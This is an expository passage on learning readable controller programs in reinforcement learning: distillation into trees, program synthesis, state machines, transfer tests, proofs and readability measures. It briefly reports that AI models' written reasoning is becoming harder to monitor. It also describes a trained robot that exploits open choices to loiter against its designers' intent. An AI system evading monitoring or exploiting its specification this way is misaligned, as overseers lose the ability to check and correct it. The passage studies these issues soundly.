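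The gap between the two setups concerns memory. It isn't evidence for or against fixed stages, because neither setup tells the model which steps to take. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the official setup because, as The Decoder reports, the setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

The result is relevant to fixed workflows because they often show the model only part of what has happened so far. StateFlow's short instructions save money, and the tools in Kumar and colleagues' workflows call a model with deliberately restricted context. Showing less can prevent confusion in a weak model, but a strong model may lose more from the missing information than it gains from the focus. A programmer who wrote the workflow for an older model might not notice the loss.

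ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, and then one to predict where the patrols would move, though nobody had divided the game into those parts beforehand.

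## How a learned controller is obtained as a readable program

In a HAM or a fixed workflow, a person writes the program, and a learner or a language model makes the choices it leaves open. Other methods produce the program itself. A person supplies a small language, typically made up of tests on sensor readings, control structures such as "if", and actions. The method returns a controller, called a programmatic policy, written in that language.

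Finding a good program is difficult because programs don't change gradually. A small change to a neural network's weights changes its behaviour slightly, so training can follow the direction of improvement. But there is no halfway version between an "if" and a "while", and replacing one with the other may change the reward enormously or not at all. Most methods therefore use a trained network to guide the search, or make the space of programs smoother.

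*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 88 works that produce readable policies. Of these, 34 fit a readable policy to an existing opaque one, and 54 learn a readable policy directly. Only eight of the 88 produce programs, while 27 produce decision trees.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the current state. Training a simple controller like this to imitate a neural network is called distillation. The simplest method is to record what the network does in many states and fit a tree to the records. The tree's mistakes then take it into states that the network never visited, for which it has no training examples.

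VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deals with this by collecting examples wherever the tree goes. Its input is a trained network with its Q-values, and its output is a tree:

1. Run the current controller, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that, and record the states it reaches.
2. Look up the network's action in each of those states, and add the results to the records from earlier rounds.
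3. Draw a sample from the records, favouring states where a mistake is costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

which is the difference between the network's value for the state and the value of the worst action there. Suppose a cart is balancing a pole. When the pole is nearly upright, the two possible pushes might be worth 150 and 149, so the weight is 1. When the pole is about to fall, they might be worth 150 and 5, so the weight is 145 and the state is 145 times as likely to enter the sample.

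Bastani and colleagues show why the weights matter with a corridor that has a large reward near its left end and a slightly smaller one at its right end. The network goes left and turns down at the last moment to collect the large reward. A copy that always goes left disagrees with the network in only one state, but it misses the turn and gets no reward. A copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, yet gets nearly as much reward as the network. Counting disagreements would favour the first copy, while weighting each disagreement by the reward it loses favours the second.

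In the Atari game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score of 21. The same procedure without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. In cart-pole, the balancing task, a tree with a single question got a perfect score. But for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, slightly below the network's 4,189. VIPER doesn't find the best possible tree for a given size, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

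The Pong tree also relied on someone turning the screen image into a short list of positions and speeds. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a tree has no loops, so it can't represent repetitive behaviour on its own.

### Filling in a sketch

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) use a richer language, but their framework, PIRL, guides the search with a sketch, a set of rules for what the program may look like. In their main experiment, the program has to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS, using 29 sensors to control the steering and the accelerator.

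Each program the sketch allows is either a PID controller, which is a standard formula engineers use to keep a measurement close to a target, or an "if" that chooses between two smaller programs. The search must find the conditions, sensors and targets, and the numbers in each formula. A sketch is a partial program, like a HAM, but the search fills each gap once, whereas a HAM learner can fill the same gap differently in every environment state.

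The search starts with a neural driver that has already learned the track. It then works as follows:

1. Record a lap by the neural driver.
2. Generate a pool of programs that imitate the recorded actions, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, and record what the neural driver would have done at each point.
4. List programs with a similar structure, tune their numbers, and switch to the one that comes closest to the neural driver's actions.
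5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

The search compares similar programs by imitation because reward changes too irregularly from one program to the next. This is the accelerator program it found for Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks, in simplified notation:

```python
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
error = target - engine_speed
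accelerator = (3.97 * error
               + 0.01 * sum_of_last_five_errors
               + 48.79 * (previous_engine_speed - engine_speed))
```

The first line tests whether the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. If it is, the second line sets a target engine speed of 0.44. Otherwise, the next two lines set the target to 0.40. The line after that calculates how far the engine speed is below the target.

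The final formula has three terms, one per line. The first presses the accelerator harder the further the engine speed is below its target. The second responds to a shortfall that persists over several readings. The third eases off the accelerator when the engine is speeding up. Suppose the target is 0.44 and the engine speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42. The first term is about 0.08 and the second is tiny, but the third is about −0.49, so the program slows the car before it overshoots the target.

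The programs were slower than the neural driver. They took 61.6 seconds per lap on the easier track, compared with 54.3, and 2 minutes 39 seconds on Aalborg, compared with 1 minute 50. Removing the "if" added less than a tenth of a second on the easier track and about six seconds on Aalborg. Without the sketch, the search found no program that could finish a lap on either track within 12 hours. Without the neural driver, it found a slow program for the easier track and none for Aalborg.

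The language required every branch to end in a PID controller, and its programs could store only the last five readings and couldn't process images.

A further problem is that the neural driver learns without any regard for what a program can express. It may come to rely on behaviour that no short program can copy. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, address this with PROPEL, which keeps the network close to the program throughout. It starts with a program π and adds a neural correction f:

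h(s) = π(s) + λ f(s)

λ limits the size of the correction. PROPEL trains f by gradient steps while the program stays fixed, then finds a new program that imitates the combined controller h. It discards the old correction and repeats the process from the new program. The final output is a program with no network attached.

Verma and colleagues prove that errors in imitating h don't accumulate from round to round. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, so that there are no misleading local optima. This is a strong assumption for a task like racing. In experiments on three control tasks, including TORCS, PROPEL did significantly better than earlier methods for learning programs. Its programs were still decision trees or "if" statements that choose between standard controllers.

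### Searching a learned space of programs

Trivedi and colleagues wanted to avoid both the templates and the neural teacher. They worked with Karel, a simple language for controlling a robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The language has five actions, five tests (such as whether the way ahead is clear), loops and "if" statements. Their method, LEAPS, has two stages.

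In the first stage, which doesn't involve any particular task, LEAPS generates 50,000 random programs and uses most of them to train two networks. One converts a program into a list of numbers, and the other converts the numbers back into a program. Training rewards the networks for reproducing the program's behaviour as well as its text, so "move twice" and "move, then move" should have similar numbers even though their text differs.

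In the second stage, LEAPS searches these numbers for a program that solves a given task. It samples a batch of points, decodes each into a program, runs the programs, and shifts the next batch towards the points whose programs earned the most reward. A small step between points usually changes the program's behavior only modestly, which isn't true of small edits to the program text.

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) gives scores on small grids for LEAPS and for a neural policy that saw the whole grid. LEAPS matched the neural policy at climbing stairs and escaping a maze, and scored higher on two other tasks, 0.81 to 0.32 and 0.45 to 0.29. It scored lower on Harvester, where the robot collects markers, with 0.45 against the neural policy's 0.90.

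The search can involve tens of thousands of programs. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) counted the different programs that LEAPS tried, which ranged from 295 for a maze to 30,278 for a task called TopOff. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write programs using the same 50,000 examples. It tried at most 63 programs per task and matched or beat LEAPS on all six tasks except TopOff.

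Karel programs have no variables. A program can repeat an action a fixed number of times, but it can't store where it has been or how many markers it has found.

### Training a blurred program

Another route makes the program itself gradual. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, use a language in which a program is a chain of "if" statements, each testing whether a weighted sum of the state's features is above zero. One of their programs for cart-pole has a single test:

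−0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × velocity − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × angular velocity > 0

If this is true, the cart goes left, and otherwise it goes right. The program earns the maximum score of 500.

To train such a program with gradients, DiPRL temporarily replaces each yes-or-no test with a probability. If the weighted sum is x, the program takes the "if" branch with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). DiPRL also gives each possible number of tests its own probability. The agent acts on a blend of all the possible programs, and every part of the blend can change smoothly.

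The blend must eventually become one program. An earlier method, π-PRL, trains the blend, then keeps only the most likely program and trains it a little more. Discarding the other programs can destroy much of what the agent has learned, because they may have contributed useful behaviour.

DiPRL instead penalises uncertainty about the program's length during training. It measures this with entropy:

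H = −Σ p(d) log p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability of a program with d levels. H is zero when only one length is possible. For any H, the most likely program has probability at least e⁻ᴴ, so when H falls to 0.1, picking that program discards less than 10% of the blend. The penalty starts weak and grows, because a strong penalty early can commit the learner to a poor program. Hu and colleagues also tried fixed penalties, but none was reliable on every task.

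The table gives average rewards over three runs. PPO is a standard method for training neural policies. DoorKey is a small puzzle, and the other two tasks involve simulated robots.

| | DoorKey | HalfCheetah Hurdle | Ant CrossMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural policy (PPO) | 0.97 | −780 | −657 |
| VIPER tree copied from PPO | 0.55 | −1,107 | −997 |
| π-PRL, blend | 0.63 | 250 | 363 |
| π-PRL, most likely program | 0.32 | −849 | −506 |
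| π-PRL, after more training | 0.66 | −444 | −224 |
| DiPRL program | 0.95 | 724 | 220 |

DiPRL beats the neural PPO policy by a wide margin on the robot tasks, but these tasks are known to be hard for plain PPO, which makes it a weak baseline there. On three easier control tasks where PPO works well, it did modestly better than DiPRL. DiPRL's programs cannot use loops or memory, and Hu and colleagues warn that when a task needs them, DiPRL may converge to a readable but inferior program.

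### Choosing among rules that people already use

The same researchers took a different approach to factory scheduling in *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026). The problem is to process a set of jobs on a set of machines as quickly as possible, when each job must visit the machines in a given order. Factories often use simple rules for this, such as doing the shortest operation first. The paper's method, ProRL, learns a program that switches between five such rules based on five measures, such as the share of machines that are free. The rules therefore serve as hand-written options.

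ProRL doesn't need a neural network. It makes random changes to the program's structure, tunes the numbers in each new version, keeps the best program, and repeats. One of the resulting programs has two tests and uses three of the rules.

Hu and colleagues limit programs to a depth of four because large ones are hard to read. They prove an upper bound on the loss in performance that shrinks exponentially with depth, if each test divides the remaining states finely enough. If every test halved the region of remaining states in the required sense, four levels would reduce the bound to a sixteenth of its starting value. The bound could still be large if values change sharply from state to state.

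The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best ones known, for three sizes of problem from a standard collection.

| | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 50 jobs, 20 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five rules for each problem | 17.7% | 16.6% | 7.7% |
| Neural policy choosing among the rules | 17.0% | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| ProRL program | 9.1% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Best neural scheduler | 6.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
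| Conventional solver, one hour | 0.02% | 2.8% | 3.9% |

The program clearly beats a neural policy that chooses from the same five rules. But other neural schedulers pick individual operations or improve complete schedules, which ProRL's language can't express. The best of them did better than ProRL on 13 of the 16 sets of problems.

ProRL also trained on each problem separately, for up to 10,000 attempts, so the results don't show whether a program would work on a new problem. But after 100 attempts, which took about 50 seconds, ProRL already beat the neural policy that chose among the rules.

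### Programs written by a language model

A language model can write a controller in ordinary Python, so nobody has to design a special language. It is less good at choosing exact numbers, and a sensible controller with the wrong numbers may fail completely. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, therefore divide the work. A person provides a description of the task, a scoring function and some starter code. The system then repeats four steps:

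1. Show the model two of the best programs so far and ask for a better one.
2. Replace every number in the new program with an adjustable parameter.
3. Tune the parameters over 100 rounds of simulation, by making random changes and keeping those that help.
4. Store the program with its score.

The model was a small one, with seven billion parameters, and ran on two consumer graphics cards.

One task is to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The program the system found has two cases. If the pendulum is more than about 28 degrees from upright, the motor pushes at full strength in the direction the pendulum is already moving, which builds up the swing. Closer to upright, the motor applies a correction in proportion to the pendulum's angle and speed.

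Tuning the numbers raised the score on all five tasks compared with the same search without tuning. The score rose from 533 to 591 for the pendulum and from 34 to 153 for a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk backwards. These results don't show how the programs would compare with a neural policy.

The tuning can also undo the model's logic. In a program for catching a ball in a cup, one test checks whether the distance between the ball and the cup is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the test is always true and has no effect.

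Python could express almost any controller, but these programs take only the current observation as input and have no memory of earlier steps. Bosio and colleagues leave adding memory to future work.

### Controllers with modes

Some tasks are hard to solve unless the agent remembers what it is in the middle of doing. For example, a car leaving a tight space between two parked cars has to edge forward, then back, then forward again. At the same position it may need to go either way, depending on which part of the manoeuvre it has reached, so a rule based on position alone doesn't work.

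Rajabpour and colleagues describe a method that Inala and others published in 2020, which learns a finite state machine for such tasks. Each machine state, or mode, has its own action, and conditions on the sensor readings determine when to switch. In the parking task, the actions are constants, and each condition compares readings with fixed numbers. An example machine works like this:

- In one mode, the car drives forward and steers left. If it gets within 0.30 of the car in front, it switches to the next mode.
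- In that mode, it reverses and steers right, and then returns to driving forward.
- Once it has cleared the car in front, a third mode straightens it and the machine stops.

This has the same parts as a machine in a HAM, except that it leaves no choices open.

Inala's method uses a teacher and a student rather than editing a machine one part at a time. The teacher searches for complete sequences of actions that get the car out, without regard to modes or loops. The student groups similar stretches of those sequences into modes and searches for conditions that would switch between them at the right moments. The teacher then searches again, this time favoring sequences close to what the student's machine does, so that its solutions become easier to express as a machine. PROPEL keeps its network close to its program for the same reason.

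Rajabpour and colleagues ran the method 30 times and compared it with a neural policy. The machines got the car out from 26% of the starting positions they trained on, and the neural policy from 86%.

Trivedi and colleagues object that state machines become unwieldy for complex behaviour, because the number of possible switches grows with the square of the number of modes. Four modes have 12 possible switches, and 20 modes have 380. One answer is to make each mode a whole synthesized program, as the *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (Lin and others, 2024) does to handle long tasks. Each program can contain its own loops and tests, so a few modes can cover a lot of behaviour. The result is much closer to a HAM with subroutines, except that a search writes the subroutines.

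### Do programs transfer better than networks?

Early papers reported that programs worked much better in new settings than neural networks did. In PIRL's experiments, programs trained on one track could drive on others, while the neural drivers crashed. The programs also drove much further when key sensors failed. On the easier track, with each of two sensors blocked half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the neural driver drove 21 metres. Trivedi and colleagues found a similar advantage for programs in moving from small Karel grids to 100-by-100 grids.

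Rajabpour, Lelis and colleagues suspected that the comparisons had not isolated the effect of the policy's form from other differences. In TORCS, the programs drove more slowly, and a slow car is less likely to crash on an unfamiliar bend. They therefore halved the reward for speed and trained new neural drivers. The table gives the percentage of drivers that could complete the new track, counting only those that had mastered the training track.

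| Track | Program | Neural driver, original reward | Neural driver, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier training track | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 (new) | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

So a neural driver can transfer if its reward doesn't encourage it to race. But training was unreliable. Only 13 of 30 neural drivers learned the easier track and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, so the perfect transfer from Aalborg is a result from just four drivers.

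In Karel, the difference was what the policies could see. The programs could test only the squares around the robot, while one of the original neural policies saw the whole grid. Another had the same limited view as the programs, but used a complicated network with memory that was hard to train. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the limited view and its own last action. These are the scores on the large grids:

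| Task | LEAPS program | Network that sees the whole grid | Simple network with a limited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

A policy that sees only part of the maze can learn a rule such as following the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. If a network sees the whole grid, it has many chances to rely on details that are true only of small grids.

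Parking was the only task where the networks didn't reliably catch up. In tighter spaces than those used in training, the state machines' average success rate fell from 26% to 16%, and the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. Two of the 30 state machines solved every test case, and none of the networks did.

These results undermine the claim that programs transfer better because they are programs. The choice of language still matters, because a language that can test only nearby squares builds in the restriction that helped the simple network. With a network, someone has to realise that the restriction is needed and add it. The same pattern appeared in the comparisons of flat and hierarchical learners.

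Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on tasks that need an algorithm with structured memory, such as a list of places still to visit. They tested this on mazes with few walls, where following a wall no longer works. A neural policy with memory scored 0.09 on the training mazes. A language model that wrote programs and improved them by trial produced breadth-first search, a textbook method that finds a shortest path in a maze of any size. The comparison was unequal, though, because breadth-first search jumps between distant squares as it explores, while a robot in the maze would have to walk between them.

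## What reading a controller's program reveals and what it hides

If writing a controller as a program doesn't by itself make it work better in new settings, the main remaining reason to do so is that a person can read it. Verma and colleagues argued from the start that programs are easier to interpret than neural networks, and that people can verify them with symbolic methods, which establish facts about a program by reasoning about its text. This argument is strongest for a short program with every number filled in, and weaker for a HAM, because the agent's learned choices aren't part of the text.

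### Reading, editing and proving

If an engineer thinks the car in the Aalborg racing program is too slow away from the middle of the track, they can raise the target engine speed for that case. A neural driver has no single weight for the target speed, so the engineer would probably have to change the reward and retrain it. Reading a program can also reveal mistakes that don't affect the score, such as the always-true test in the ball-and-cup program.

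The cart-pole program from Hu and colleagues is small enough to prove things about by hand. It pushes the cart left if

−0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × velocity − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × angular velocity > 0

and right otherwise. Positive numbers mean "to the right", and the angle is in radians. Suppose someone wants to be sure that the controller always pushes right when the cart is right of centre and moving right, and the pole is leaning right and still falling that way. The proof takes four steps:

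1. In every such state, all four measurements are positive.
2. The program multiplies each of them by a negative number, so each of the four products is negative.
3. The whole sum is therefore below −0.16.
4. A number below −0.16 is not above zero, so the program pushes right.

This proof covers infinitely many states, which simulation could not do. Trying to prove the mirror image reveals a small bias. If the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole leans left by 0.02 radians, the sum is −0.16 + 0.132 = −0.028, so the controller pushes right, which makes the pole fall further. It doesn't push left until the lean exceeds 0.16 / 6.6, or about 0.024 radians (1.4 degrees). The program still earns the maximum score, so the bias does no harm in the standard task. To remove it, one could delete the −0.16 and retest the program.

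Neither result proves that the pole stays up. To prove that, someone would have to model how the cart and pole move and show that every push from a safe state leads to another safe state.

For larger controllers, people use automatic solvers. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated lunar lander. The solver looks for any state in which the lander is close to the ground and the controller would push it downwards, which might make it crash. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the controller is free of that fault. Kohler and colleagues ran such checks on small neural networks and found that the time needed fell exponentially as the networks became simpler. They generated 500 checks per task at random, because nobody knows how to write a set that covers every risk.

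Proofs about ordinary software have recently become much easier to produce. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. Kleppmann expected this change in *Prediction* (2025), because a small, trusted checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. As proofs get easier, the harder job is to state the right property. The cart-pole proof needed only four short steps, but it doesn't show whether the pole will fall, which is what the cart-pole's owner needs to know.

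A partial program also allows proofs that don't depend on what the agent learns. The taxi program attempts Pickup only at the passenger's square, so no completion of it can attempt Pickup anywhere else, even at the first step of training, when the agent is still choosing directions at random. The cart-pole proof, by contrast, holds only while the weights have those signs, which further training could change.

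### The robot that stayed in the mail room

Many properties that a reader would take for granted don't hold for every completion of a program. Andre and Russell discovered this with their Deliver-Patrol robot. They wrote its program on the assumption that the robot should patrol the four places with extra rewards, A, B, C and D, whenever it had no mail to deliver. The Patrol routine picks one of these places and calls the Nav routine to go there. If mail arrives, the program interrupts the patrol. The agent learns the patrol order and the routes.

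The trained robot waited in the mail room, although anyone who read the program before training would expect it to make its rounds and break off when there was mail. The rewards Andre and Russell had set penalized late deliveries so heavily that waiting for the mail was the best thing to do. Patrol still gave Nav a destination, but the agent used the choices the program left open to stay in the mail room, so the name Nav no longer described what the routine did.

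Andre and Russell then added constraints that prevented loitering. The robot went back to travelling to its destinations, and it earned less reward.

Whether the loitering was a fault depends on what the patrol was for. If the building's owner wanted it for security, the reward left out something important, and the stricter program was worth the loss. If the reward was complete, the programmers were wrong about how to do the job. Reading the program couldn't settle which was the case, and it hadn't revealed the loitering beforehand. Once the loitering had been observed, reading the program did show which open choices made it possible and where to add a constraint. Andre and Russell recommend a debugging cycle of this kind, in which the designer examines what the agent has learned and adjusts the program.

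The name of a routine in a HAM may not describe what the routine does after training. The learner optimizes only total reward, so it may use a routine for something the programmer never intended. A local goal would keep the name accurate, as in MAXQ, where a well-trained Navigate goes to its target.

### Where the learned choices are

A person can look up any single choice that a HAM agent has learned. When the robot is in the mail room and Nav has A as its destination, the table contains a value for each option, and the agent takes the option with the highest value. But the Deliver-Patrol table has 15,800 values, and each is just a total of expected future reward, with no record of which events would produce it. ALisp's three-part values are a little more informative. If most of a choice's value is exit value, most of the reward is expected after the current routine ends.

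Programs that call a language model have a similar problem, since their code doesn't show how the model makes its choices. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which a person or a monitoring program can read. But this reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

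### Programs that are hard to follow

A program can be hard to read even when it has no open choices. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) point out in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that a neural network is itself a program, written in a language for adding layers and nodes.

One of the factory scheduling programs from Hu and colleagues is a good test, because it is short and its inputs have names. In simplified notation, it is:

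```python
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    rule = "most work remaining"
elif -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    rule = "fewest operations remaining"
else:
    rule = "shortest operation"
```

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are available. LD measures how evenly the load is spread over the machines, JD how evenly the remaining time is spread over the jobs, and ST the balance of the shortest remaining operations. Hu and colleagues say that users can understand, verify and edit programs like this.

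Each line is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to say in words when the program uses each rule. When LD, AO, JD and ST are all 0.5, the program applies "most work remaining" if fewer than about 78% of the machines are free and "fewest operations remaining" otherwise, and it never uses "shortest operation". If ST rises to 1, the program stops using "most work remaining" and applies "fewest operations remaining" whenever more than about 5% of the machines are free. A factory manager could work out any single decision with a calculator, but would have trouble predicting how changing one weight would affect a whole schedule. Bashir and colleagues expect trees of weighted sums to be readable when they are small and have few inputs, but not when they are deep and have many.

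A program can also be too long to read in full. VIPER's tree for the half-cheetah robot has 9,757 nodes. If the tree is well balanced, a person could trace one decision in 12 or 13 tests, but would have to go through thousands to read the whole tree.

The program's inputs can also come from a neural network that its code doesn't show. Readable controllers for Atari games usually work with the positions of objects rather than the screen image. If a network has to find the ball first, a condition such as "the ball is above the paddle" is only as reliable as that network. A proof about the program then shows only how it responds to the reported position, which may be wrong.

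### State machines extracted from networks

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with a trained network and extracting a state machine from it. They used recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from one step to the next as a memory. Their method has four steps:

1. Train two small networks to compress the memory and the observations into codes made up only of −1, 0 and 1, and to restore the originals from those codes.
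2. Insert them into the original network, so that all information has to pass through the codes, and retrain it if its behaviour has changed.
3. Run the result and record which memory code follows each combination of memory code and observation code. Each memory code becomes a machine state, and each observation code becomes a symbol.
4. Merge states and symbols wherever this doesn't change the machine's behaviour.

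For the Atari game Pong, this reduced a machine with 373 states and 372 symbols to one with three states and ten symbols, which still got the perfect score of 21. Each of the three states stands for one action. The next state depends only on the current symbol, so the machine needs no memory. The machine for Bowling has only one symbol, so it ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of moves. Koul and colleagues note that this isn't obvious from watching it play.

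The small machines are less readable than they look, because a network still produces the symbols from the screen image and the symbols have no built-in meaning. A person can see that a certain symbol leads to "move right" without knowing what the screen looks like when that symbol occurs.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging states made the machines harder to interpret. In the smallest Pong machine, frames that look unrelated to a person lead to the same state, because merging preserves behaviour without regard to meaning. They therefore went back to the larger, unmerged machines and simplified only the diagrams, for example by drawing a long sequence without branches as a single arrow. This left the decision points, where the next step depends on what the agent observes.

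The Pong machine had only one decision point left. The agent reached it once per round and followed one of three branches, but the frames that led to different branches were almost identical. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the machine was responding to that difference.

Danesh and colleagues tested whether such decisions mattered by removing branches one at a time and sending the machine down the most common branch instead. They restored a branch only if the score fell by more than a set amount. The table gives some of the results.

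| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Seaquest | 46 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Cart-pole | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar lander | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

All seven Atari machines ended up with no decision points and no loss of score. Each could play its game as a fixed sequence of actions because these versions of the games have no randomness. Danesh and colleagues compare the discarded decisions to a driver choosing between two equally good routes by whether the temperature is odd or even. The driver's choice depends on the temperature, but an observer would be wrong to conclude that temperature matters for getting to the shop.

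Two machines play Pong perfectly. One has three states, responds to the screen at every step and uses no memory. The other has hundreds of states and ignores the screen. Reading only one of them would give a misleading idea of what an agent needs to win.

The method worked better on two simple control tasks. The cart-pole machine pushes left until the pole's speed crosses a threshold, then pushes right until the pole's speed and angle trigger a switch back. But the lunar lander's machine kept 184 decision points, and Danesh and colleagues found it hard to describe concisely. On Atari games with randomness, the machines consisted mostly of separate sequences that rarely met.

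### When the copy differs from the original

An extracted program may also behave differently from the network. In Breakout, Koul and colleagues' network scored 773 and the best extracted machine scored 423. The machine never pressed the fire button, which a player has to do to continue after clearing the first board. This situation was too rare for the compression networks to learn to reproduce it accurately.

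A fault like this would barely lower the average agreement between the machine and the network, since the two could match at almost every step before the machine got stuck. Even a copy that picks the same action as the network 99% of the time will differ about ten times in 1,000 steps, and each difference may take it into states the network would never have reached.

How much this matters depends on which controller people run. If they run the readable copy, a difference from the network may reduce reward, but it doesn't mislead anyone, because the program they read is the one in control. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues for this approach. It distils networks into tree programs and reports that these programs match the original networks and that people can explain and edit them. If people instead run the network and use the copy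 to explain it, every difference is a mistake in the explanation, and a proof about the copy doesn't apply to the network.

### The opponent's paddle

Inspection has also exposed a real fault, again in Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that describe the game as named objects and relations between them, such as the distance between a paddle and the ball. The agents choose their actions using only these descriptions, so a person can check which ones they rely on.

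Delfosse and colleagues found that agents playing Pong were tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This works because the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's. The problem doesn't show up in the score, but an agent with this habit could fail against an opponent that moved differently. The researchers report that nobody had noticed the problem before, although Pong is one of the most familiar tests in the field, and that their method also let them correct it.

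This is good evidence for readable inputs in particular, because the finding depended on a named quantity for the opponent's paddle and on a person recognising that a good player shouldn't need it. Given Danesh and colleagues' results, an agent's use of an input doesn't show that its performance depends on that input. The direct test is to hide the opponent's paddle or change how it moves, and see whether the agent plays worse.

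### Measuring how readable a program is

Researchers often claim that a program is readable and offer only the printed program as evidence. Bashir and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had systematically evaluated the readability of programmatic policies. They suggested this was because study participants would need to understand both the task and programming.

Kohler and colleagues summarise user studies of models that classify data, which found that people understand decision trees more easily than models built from equations, including neural networks, and that a model's size also affects how readable people find it. But unlike a classifier's decisions, a controller's decisions affect the situations it faces later, so someone could understand every test in the Deliver-Patrol program and still not expect the robot to loiter.

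Bashir and colleagues proposed a cheaper measure, LINT, that uses language models instead of people. One model explains a program in everyday language, and a second tries to rebuild the program from that explanation. A third checks the explanation for programming jargon, because otherwise the explanation could just restate the code. The score is how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original, taking the best of five attempts.

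They tested this with programs deliberately made harder to read. On ten standard programming problems, GPT-4 rebuilt every clear program and none of the versions from a contest for unreadable code. They then took programs that play MicroRTS, a small strategy game, and added lines that did nothing. The table gives the percentage of game states in which the rebuilt program chose the same actions as the original.

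| | Original program | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs found by a search | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Programs written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The scores fall as expected. As a baseline, a different program picked at random from the same search agreed with the original 73.3% of the time. So with 23 useless lines added, the explanation was no more help by this measure than a randomly picked program.

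A program can also get a high LINT score despite being misunderstood. In one example, the original program gives top priority to training workers and the rebuilt version doesn't, but both behave identically because the player can't afford or build anything else at the start of the game. Bashir and colleagues add that the language model may know more about strategy games than the people who need to read the program, or less than they do about an unusual programming language. They regard user studies as the gold standard and warn against training a system to maximise the LINT score.

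Kohler and colleagues' measure, which requires no people or language models, builds on Lipton's distinction between the effort of working out one decision by hand and the effort of reading the whole model. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a stand-in for the first, and the program's size in bytes for the second. Before measuring, they "unfold" each controller by rewriting it as plain Python with every multiplication and comparison written out. Without this step, a controller with thousands of weights could appear as a single library call, and controllers of the same type got similar scores regardless of size.

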